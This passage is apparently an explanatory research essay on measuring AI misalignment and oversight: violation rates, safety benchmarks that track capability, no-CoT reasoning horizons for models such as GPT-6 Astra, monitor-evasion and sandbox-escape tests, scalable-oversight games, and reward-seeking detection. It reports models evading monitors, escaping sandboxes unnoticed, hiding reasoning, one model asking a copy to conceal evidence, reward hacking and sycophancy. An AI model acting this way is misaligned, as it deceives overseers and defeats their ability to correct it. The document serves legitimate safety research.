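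The difference matters for violations too. If half of all tasks offer no temptation and the other half carry a 0.2% chance of a violation per hour, the average chance at the start is still 0.1% per hour. The results for runs of 2 or 40 hours are almost the same as before. But after 693 hours, only 38% of runs would contain a violation instead of 50%, and the share could never pass 50%, because half of the tasks never produce one. The half-life would be infinite, even though the agent would be quite likely to misbehave on any long task that tempted it.

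An agent's own mistakes can also change the rate. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, and inserted errors into the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reasoned before answering. If misbehaviour similarly made further misbehaviour more likely, one bad run might contain dozens of violations, and a count of violations per hour would mostly reflect a handful of runs.

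Recording only the first violation in each run avoids this. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a different event, recording the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode. It treats agents that have not made a claim after 20 steps as *censored*, meaning the event would have come later, if at all. Medical researchers treat patients who are still alive at the end of a study in the same way. The approach suits runs of different lengths, because an honest two-hour run counts as evidence about only the first two hours of a 40-hour run.

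A violation rate per hour depends on whose hours are counted. METR counts the hours a human would need for the task, and agents usually work faster. If an agent does five hours of human work in one hour, a rate of 0.1% per human hour becomes about 0.5% per agent hour. As agents speed up, the rate per agent hour rises even if the rate per human hour does not. The rate per human hour is better for comparing models, but the rate per agent hour matters more to the people who have to notice a violation and stop it.

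A third denominator is the number of *opportunities*, occasions when the model could have misbehaved and gained something by it. If 50 of 1,000 runs offer a way to cheat and the model takes it in 10, it cheats in 1% of runs but at 20% of opportunities. If its successor gets harder tasks, finds a way to cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs and takes it in 15, the rate per run rises to 1.5% while the rate per opportunity falls to 15%. The rate per opportunity comes closest to measuring propensity, but someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity, and a capable model may find ways to cheat that the testers never thought of.

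### Barak's two lines

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, plots alignment against capability without units. One rising line shows how aligned models are, and a steeper one shows how aligned they need to be. The second is steeper because a more capable model does more important work, so its mistakes do more harm. Barak says dishonesty, reward hacking and resistance to attack remain unsolved problems, and Barak's technical research focuses mainly on "increasing the slope of the 'alignment line'".

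The horizontal axis, capability, is logarithmic, but Barak left the scale of the vertical axis vague. One reader pointed out that the choice of scale changes the claim. If the vertical axis is linear, each tenfold increase in capability requires only the same fixed amount of extra alignment, which seems too optimistic. If it is logarithmic, the gap between the two lines represents a ratio, so a gap that looks small could be enormous. Barak replied that some version of a logarithmic axis might make sense, since the probability of error should fall by some factor when capability increases tenfold.

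In an invented example, the harm from one error grows in proportion to capability, so the error rate must fall tenfold for each tenfold increase in capability to keep expected harm constant. If the error rate falls only fourfold, expected harm grows 2.5 times.

| Capability | Actual error rate | Error rate needed | Gap in percentage points | Actual rate ÷ needed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 0 | 1 |
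| 10 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 0.21 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.063% | 0.004% | 0.06 | 16 |

The lines move steadily apart on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis they move apart and then come together until they are almost indistinguishable near 100% good behaviour. The logarithmic graph matches expected harm, which is 16 times as high at the end as at the start. A company could publish the linear graph in good faith and reassure people about a problem that was getting worse.

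Barak accepts that the gap could cause serious damage, and suggests that people might compensate by keeping AI out of the most dangerous work or by investing more in safety, as the aviation industry did. In the formula for expected harm, keeping AI out of dangerous work lowers the harm per error rather than the error rate.

Some critics disagree with Barak about how closely measured alignment tracks actual alignment, and no choice of scale can settle that. Barak later sketched other versions of the graph to capture their views. In one, models develop long-term aims of their own only once they are capable enough to hide them. In another, they already have such aims. The line that researchers can measure would look reassuring in both, as it would in Barak's preferred version, where measured and actual alignment stay fairly close.

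Another reader suggested splitting the frequency of scheming into a product of four factors: how far a model resists correction, whether it has misaligned goals, whether it can get around safeguards, and how well it understands its situation. As with a 50-step task, the product can stay near zero while its parts change a lot. If three of the factors rise from 0.2 to 0.8 while the fourth stays at 0.01, the product rises from 0.00008 to 0.005, a change too small to see on most graphs. If the fourth then reaches 0.5, the product rises to 0.26. Plotting the factors separately would give earlier warning, if researchers can measure each one.

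### Safety scores that measure capability

Even with a sensible axis and denominator, a safety score can rise simply because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* developed a way to check for this. It gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the single weighted combination of 12 ordinary benchmarks that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the differences in the models' results on those benchmarks. The paper then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability, where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse.

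| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safety training | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −50% |
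| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −67% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, ETHICS measures capability as much as most capability benchmarks do. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability or compute. In this sample, models that scored higher on ETHICS did not behave better in the adventures, and more capable models flattered users more. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the signs of these correlations may have changed since.

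The choice of formula can determine the result even when the models' answers stay the same. *Safetywashing* looked at *calibration*. A calibrated model is right, for example, on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% probability. One common formula, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the assigned probability and the actual outcome. Across language models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Another formula, which compares only the assigned probability with the actual success rate, had a 20.1% correlation.

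A score can produce a clean trend partly because it measures capability. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues recommend for smoothing out artificial jumps, reflects both calibration and capability. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. In the score's simplest form, where lower is better, it scores 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always gives 85% confidence is worse calibrated, yet it scores about 0.06 because it is right more often.

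*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in tests of AI agents. In R-Judge, one of its four benchmarks, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with results on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on F1, higher than five of the 21 models.

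A small sample of models can also show a correlation that disappears in a larger one. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between judging records well and refusing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A trend line through the flagship models of one or two companies usually has seven points or fewer.

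Tests that share a name don't necessarily measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Results on one version of BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that concepts such as bias may have several parts, so weak agreement does not prove that any one test is bad. But a company can change the apparent trend in "safety" by choosing another benchmark with the same label.

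These results make it hard to choose a score for tracking misalignment over time. A score that closely follows capability gives a clear line but may add nothing to METR's graph, while one unrelated to capability measures something separate but may show no trend as models grow. *Safetywashing* also warns that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since random numbers would have one too.

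A measure of misalignment can be sound even if it correlates strongly with capability. Greater capability may make models misbehave less, for example because they understand instructions better, and users benefit whatever the reason. Statistically removing the effect of capability would then hide a real improvement. Whether an improvement comes from capability matters more for forecasting and for deciding what to work on. *Safetywashing* argues that researchers should concentrate on problems that persist or get worse as models grow, and leave those that shrink.

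Comparing equally capable models from different years, as in the first section's example of misreported work, helps separate the two. A score that doesn't change with capability could still improve from year to year in such comparisons. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should compare models separately on each kind of behaviour. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the strongest link they found was between two tests that both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests.

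## Measuring how much oversight can still see

Some capabilities determine how much of a model's work anyone can see. One is how much the model can figure out before it writes anything down. Researchers measure this on METR's scale, which is the time a task takes a person. A model's *no-CoT time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time when it must answer immediately, without writing a chain of thought (CoT).

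### Why nobody can read unwritten reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes long lists of numbers through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, as a person does with long division on paper. Overseers can read those notes but can decode only fragments of the numbers inside the layers, so when a model reaches a conclusion there, they see the answer but not the steps that led to it.

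*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, described AI models' written reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety because people can search it for intent to misbehave. It also warned that this opportunity may be fragile.

Early experiments by METR fit this account. Monitors that could read an agent's reasoning were highly effective when the agent needed to reason to do its hidden task. They were also better at detecting tasks that took many tokens or that the agent often got wrong. Monitors are therefore most likely to miss tasks that the agent finds easy, and a longer no-CoT horizon means that more tasks are easy in this sense.

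### Adapting METR's method

*Think Fast* (2026) made the broadest measurement, using models released between 2019 and April 2026. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks. The suite has 37 benchmarks. On 31 of them the model answers with a single token, and on the other six it writes something longer, such as a program, but is not allowed to reason first. The subjects include school exams, competition mathematics, sudoku, chess, coding, and judging whether another AI's work contains sabotage.

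As in METR's method, the researchers fit a logistic curve to success against human time, but short questions require some changes. A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, so they correct for chance. The usual correction is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

GPT-5.5 got 64% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the score corrected for guessing is (0.64 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 52%.

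Every benchmark has equal weight, so one with 36 questions counts as much as one with 5,250. The researchers estimate uncertainty by resampling, as METR does, but also allow for errors in the human times.

GPT-5.5's estimated no-CoT horizon was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. The top of that interval is 74 times the bottom, a far wider range than most of METR's. Based on the trend up to April 2026, the median forecast in *Think Fast* was that no-CoT horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

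GPT-6 Astra took the test on September 7, 2026. The researchers think its horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and are fairly confident that it is between 8 minutes and an hour. Even 8 minutes would exceed the forecast for 2028, and the middle of the likely range is close to the forecast for 2030.

Astra's likely range lies entirely inside GPT-5.5's interval, so the two horizons alone do not prove a jump. The benchmark scores behind them are better evidence. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher on average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles about finding a rule, accuracy rose from 28% to 92%. Some of the gain may come from a new prompt the researchers gave Astra, which made it better at answering immediately, but they doubt that this affects the comparison much.

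### Ten benchmarks that do not exist

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had done so on four. This saturation is worse than at the top of METR's own suite. Astra solved nearly everything on some benchmarks but did badly on others that take people only a few minutes, such as the number puzzle KenKen, where it got 15%. Human time is therefore a poor predictor of which questions it will get right. The fitted curve is almost flat and falls to 50% only at a human time far longer than most of the tasks take.

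The best-fitting curve on the real short-answer benchmarks gives Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours, which the researchers do not believe. They added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This made the curve about twice as steep.

| Benchmarks used | Best-fitting 50% horizon | Median of the resampled fits (95% interval) |
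|---|---|---|
| 31 real, short answers | 2.5 h | 7.2 h (13 min to beyond the range of the tasks) |
| The same, plus 10 imaginary | 19 min | 23 min (8 min–1 h) |
| 37 real, including longer answers | 4.1 h | 12.5 h (35 min–1,157 h) |
| The same, plus 10 imaginary | 25 min | 32 min (13 min–1.3 h) |

The imaginary benchmarks cut the short-answer estimate by a factor of eight. A commenter objected that this assumption seemed unsupported. Anyone who trusts the logistic curve should accept its prediction from the real data. If that prediction is wrong, the researchers need other evidence for the replacement.

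The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when a model has saturated so many of the tasks, and that a no-CoT horizon of 32 hours is implausible. Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would presumably fail longer versions. When they varied the assumption, the median estimate was 1.6 hours with a single imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks and 13 minutes with twenty benchmarks starting at one hour. They conceded that the approach is "not super principled".

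The objection is right about the precise figure, which ranges from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, about a factor of seven, depending on how many failures the researchers assume. But it is hard to find a reasonable assumption that brings Astra back to the old trend. Their most conservative estimate, which drops every benchmark on which Astra's results did not vary, is 9.2 minutes. They say this is probably too low because it excludes the tasks Astra does best.

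The post also gives a lower figure for Astra, based on only the 16 benchmarks with enough variation to give it a usable horizon of their own. These horizons run from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage from a record of actions. An appendix puts the median at two to three minutes and suggests comparing it with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes (the figures in its own table give a median of about four). That comparison would suggest almost no progress only because it leaves out most of the benchmarks on which Astra improved most.

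The 80% horizon changes much less when the imaginary benchmarks are added, rising from about 60 seconds on the real short-answer benchmarks to 1.5 minutes. This is because it depends mainly on short tasks, and the suite has plenty of them. For no-CoT reasoning, it may be the better number to track until somebody builds longer tasks, although METR treats its own 80% horizon as secondary. It is also more relevant to a plan that must work nearly every time.

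### Mathematics on its own

In December 2025, before *Think Fast* appeared, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) applied METR's method to easy competition math problems. Testing only one subject avoids averaging over KenKen and exam questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes without chain of thought, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The human times are weak evidence because they are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical entrant in AIME, an American school math competition, would need.

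At that rate, the best models would have reached 7 to 8 minutes by September 2026. Astra's horizon was 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41, on the competition mathematics in the *Think Fast* suite. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before release, separately estimated Astra's horizon on mathematics at 30 minutes.

AISI's figure had risen to about 40 minutes by December, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At this level, Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes. Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes 2.7 doublings, or about two years at the nine-month rate.

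These estimates come from different problem sets and all rely on rough human times, so the difference between 30 and 40 minutes means little. More importantly, in all of them Astra is several times above its predecessors. But one model isn't enough to show a trend, and a change in how OpenAI built Astra could have caused a single step up.

### What makes the horizon grow

A technical change of this kind may have happened. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the causes of no-CoT ability, cites a press report that Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes its numbers through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Looping lets a model take more consecutive steps without writing anything. If the report is correct, part of the jump comes from the design, and later gains might not come as quickly.

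The other cause is more regular. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. AI companies try to lower it during *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models with lower perplexity tend to reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability.

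The no-CoT horizon is more like METR's measure than a misbehaviour rate is, because companies compete to lower perplexity and so all push no-CoT ability in the same direction, whether or not they want it. Perplexity would also make a useful horizontal axis, since a company knows it before the rest of the model's training and could use it to forecast the no-CoT horizon months before release. draganover calls on all the leading companies to publish the relation between perplexity and the no-CoT horizon, as OpenAI has done.

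OpenAI also studied *CoT controllability*, or how well a model can follow instructions about what to include in its written reasoning. A model with full control could leave out anything incriminating. In March 2026, OpenAI reported "surprisingly low performance" on such tests and called it good news. Controllability rose with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and with longer reasoning. By November the findings were less reassuring, since reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that models' CoT will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

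### How much planning fits into half an hour

Readers of the post about Astra disagreed about how much a model could do with a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. One thought that even four minutes is enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to find out, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short for serious long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, as long as companies are competent and the model did not hide its ability in the test. This second reader doubted both conditions and found the trend extremely concerning.

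A 30-minute horizon means that a model can immediately answer about half of the questions that take a person 30 minutes. This is not quite the same as having 30 minutes to think, which is how both readers treat it. The questions include all the necessary information and have one right answer, but planning in a real company involves finding out what the safeguards are, which requires actions that leave a record. The test also covers one answer at a time, so it doesn't show whether a model can build on an unwritten plan over hundreds of steps.

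The standard no-CoT test may also underestimate what a model can work out during a long task. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 points when the researchers added meaningless text, the numbers from 1 to 500, to each question. Extra text lets a model do more computation even when the text carries no information, and a model reads and writes a lot of ordinary text during a long task.

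A no-CoT horizon measures capability, not propensity, so an honest model can have a long one. When models could do almost nothing without writing out their reasoning, a clean CoT was good evidence that a model had no elaborate plan, whatever its motives. With a no-CoT horizon of half an hour, a clean CoT rules out less, and the overseer has to rely more on evidence about propensity, which is harder to get.

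### What monitors catch

A more direct approach is to run monitors on agents and count what they detect. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI published a report on how oversight might degrade, based on 25 expert interviews and introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* In December, it published measurements from its testing of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

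Besides the mathematics tests, AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI also told models to break out of simulated *sandboxes*, environments that limit what an agent can access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

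The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of the total, as 凤凰网 reports. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. An earlier model that succeeded in 14% of attempts and never refused would have almost the same rate per run. Excluding refusals is sensible for measuring what a model can do, and AISI had tested a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off. But the increase from 15% to 45% is an increase in what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they do any of this unasked.

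OpenAI's own tests also show that Astra's CoT contains less incriminating information than earlier models' CoT, according to the company's safety documentation quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*. AISI reviewed Astra independently and also found it more opaque than its predecessors, The Stack reported in September.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of innocent runs it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.86. One that flags everything scores zero, whereas F1, the measure used in the R-Judge benchmark, gave such a monitor a respectable score.

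In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR tested many pairs of models, each made up of an agent and a monitor. The agent received an ordinary software task and a secret side task to complete without alerting the monitor. There were six main tasks, and nine side tasks that would take a person ten seconds to two hours. METR set each monitor's alarm threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs, then counted how often the agent finished the side task without being caught.

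As in METR's earlier progress report, models with longer time horizons were better both as agents and as monitors. When monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped to predict the result. Agents evaded the monitor more often when this ratio was higher. On METR's logarithmic axis, the ratio appears as the vertical distance between the two models.

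If oversight depends on the ratio of the monitor's time horizon to the agent's, its trend depends partly on which monitors companies choose. When the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a monitor that is a year older than the agent has a horizon about a tenth as long. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have been almost a third as long. A company that always monitors with its newest model keeps the ratio near 1, but it pays more and has to trust that model. A monitor as capable as the agent is not necessarily reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

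Using a monitor much larger than the model it watches does not guarantee safety either. METR found that a model with 8 billion parameters could learn to fool a monitor built on GPT-4o when trained directly against it. GPT-4o probably has about 25 times as many parameters.

Monitors caught more when they could read the agent's CoT. With GPT-5 as the agent, they caught an average of 52% of successful side tasks without the reasoning and 80% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 72% and 78%, perhaps because monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning. METR has corrected these numbers twice, and its first version put the gain for GPT-5 at 53 percentage points instead of 28. The *Think Fast* suite shows an even larger benefit. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, GPT-6 Astra as the monitor caught 99% of sabotage in one set of records when it saw the agent's reasoning and actions, and 54%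 when it saw only the actions. GPT-5.5 did almost exactly as well in both cases, so using a stronger monitor here did not make up for the missing reasoning.

METR calls its study early work. The agents had no practice at the double task and often behaved very suspiciously, so better-prepared agents could change the trends. About six innocent runs determined each alarm threshold, which made some intervals as wide as 50 percentage points. A task's length did not clearly predict how easily monitors caught it, so METR could not express monitorability as a task length. Some side tasks showed monitors almost nothing, and METR wants to measure such "silent computation" separately. The no-CoT horizon is one way to do that.

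### Elo scores for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap between overseer and overseen with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against one another. They set up four games in which a *Guard* tries to detect or stop a *Houdini*. Each model has one rating as a Guard, *G*, and another as a Houdini, *H*. The Guard's chance of winning is

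P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, it is 1/11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues then related skill in each game to general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. They expected each relation to have three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play at all. Above that level, its rating in the game rises in a straight line with general ability, until it reaches a second level where further ability does not help. The relation for a simple counting game had all three parts.

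The slopes of the lines determine whether oversight improves as all models become more capable. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini start with equal scores in a game, and for every point of general ability, the Guard gains half a point and the Houdini gains a full point. After both have gained 400 points of general ability, the Houdini is 200 points ahead and the Guard wins 24% of the time. After 800 points, the Guard wins 9% of the time. The Guard's odds shrink by the same factor with every 400 points, so they would form a straight line on a logarithmic axis, like METR's time horizons.

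| Game | What the Guard does | Who gains more from general ability | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Finds the hidden killer in a group | Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Guards | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Finds a hidden flaw in a program | Houdinis | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops a fictional AI from escaping | Guards | 9.4% |

The 400-point gap in the table is in general ability. Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than guessing, even though it is by far the highest, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In Wargames, the escaping side hardly benefited from general ability, so the low success rate probably has more to do with rules that favour escape than with the gap. The success rate at a fixed gap therefore depends on the game as much as on the models.

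Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes because more capable Houdinis were better at writing a flaw that worked. Guards were no more likely to miss a working flaw from a stronger Houdini than one from a weaker Houdini. In the matches actually played, even the strongest Houdinis rarely won much more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The 10% comes from extending the fitted lines to a larger gap.

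The success rates assume that the overseers use the best number of stages. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and so on. Each stage has a smaller gap in ability, but every stage must succeed, so three stages that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that more stages help when the Guard has the advantage at equal ability, and that a single stage is best when the Houdini does.

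They also propose a unit of time. If each round of oversight fails with probability *p*, any failure is permanent and rounds happen at intervals of τ, then the *control half-life* is the time after which the chance of still having control falls to one half:

control half-life = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

If *p* is 10%, the half-life is 6.6 years with one round a year and under seven months with one round a month. A control half-life could be plotted beside the time horizon, but the four games cannot provide a realistic *p*. Their Houdinis acted as adversaries because they were prompted to, and the escapes in Wargames happened in a story generated by another model.

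## Rates of misaligned behaviour from one model generation to the next

Knowing how a model tends to behave matters more when overseers can see less of its reasoning. To estimate this tendency, or propensity, researchers write scenarios in which a model could misbehave and run the model many times on each, because its answers vary. They use a judge to decide which responses count as misbehaviour, then report the share that do, with an uncertainty interval. To measure a trend across releases, they have to keep all of these steps the same.

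### From scenarios to a rate

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps in unusual detail. Its benchmark, EMERGE, measures *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. EMERGE covers eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Each behaviour has about 400 test items, and the model answers every open-ended prompt ten times.

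Two judge models, one from Meta and one from OpenAI, score each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Without the coherence threshold, a model damaged by training could look misaligned when it was only producing nonsense.

Domingues and colleagues include refusals of dangerous requests in the total number of responses, because refusing is good behaviour, but exclude refusals of factual questions, because they leave no answer to assess. Suppose 100 responses to factual questions include 50 refusals and 10 lies. The rate of lying is 20% under their rule and 10% if refusals are included. If refusals were included, a new model that never refused but lied in the same share of its answers would appear twice as dishonest as the old one.

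As with METR's repeated runs, the width of the confidence interval depends on how often responses to the same prompt agree. If a model gives ten responses to each of 400 prompts and 5% of the 4,000 responses are misaligned, the 95% interval runs from about 4.3% to 5.7% when all responses are independent, but from 2.9% to 7.1% when the ten responses to each prompt always agree. Even with independent responses, a researcher needs about 3,300 from each model to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 4%.

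Earlier work that Domingues and colleagues cite found that the measured rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same responses. A company that upgrades its judge between releases can therefore change its measured trend even if its models stay the same.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models after training on 13 datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across the eight behaviours. They did not compare successive releases, but the finding matters for any trend because a flat overall rate could hide a fall in sycophancy and a rise in deception.

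### Wrong aims or plain inconsistency

Even an accurate rate leaves open whether the model was pursuing anything when it misbehaved. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two possibilities with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

An AI model's bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, as when a kitchen scale always reads 200 grams too much. Its variance is how much its answers scatter around that average, as when a scale gives a different reading each time for the same object. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

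The table applies the squared-error version of the formula to an invented multiple-choice question with four options, where A is correct.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, the other three 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The models in the second and third rows are wrong equally often, but the second row's errors all point the same way.

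Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 responses per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the software problems, they recorded which automated tests each solution passed.

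The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain part of this, since models reason longer about hard questions. But when Hägele and colleagues split the responses to each question at the median length, variance also made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

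Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate at every level of difficulty, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

A model can therefore become more reliable while its failures become less coherent. Suppose bias² and variance each make up half of the error, and a tenfold increase in model size divides bias² by four and variance by two. The total error falls by 62.5%, but variance's share of it rises from 50% to 67%, and to 80% after another tenfold increase.

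The same pattern appeared in a simpler setting, where Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Averaging is little help to an agent in the real world, because it usually cannot undo its first attempt and try again. A larger reasoning budget also made models' errors slightly more coherent, except Sonnet 4's, but the effect was much smaller than the effect of natural variation in reasoning length.

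Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The choice of tasks limits this conclusion because, in their view, none involved training that rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful degree. Where training does reward the wrong thing, as in reward hacking, they worry that the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink.

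The formula also works poorly for rare misbehaviour, as the last row of the table shows. A model that gives the same wrong answer in one attempt out of ten counts as 90% incoherent. Similarly, an agent that sabotaged a task in the same way in 1% of its runs would count as 99% incoherent, even if each act of sabotage was skilful and served the same aim. High error-incoherence is therefore weak evidence that a model has no consistent bad aims, at least if it would act on such aims only occasionally.

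### Reward-seeking during one training run

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing programs that handle only the test cases. A model could have learned many separate tricks, or one general habit of working out what will earn a high score. The general habit, *reward-seeking*, is more worrying because it could carry over to situations that nobody trained for.

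Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act identically if the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

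Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. The first copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and the second learned the reverse. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the program works, so if each copy uses the style it learned that the grader prefers, it is probably following the grader. Putting the preferences in training documents instead of the prompt also made the model less likely to recognise that it was being tested.

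To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first applied it to three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

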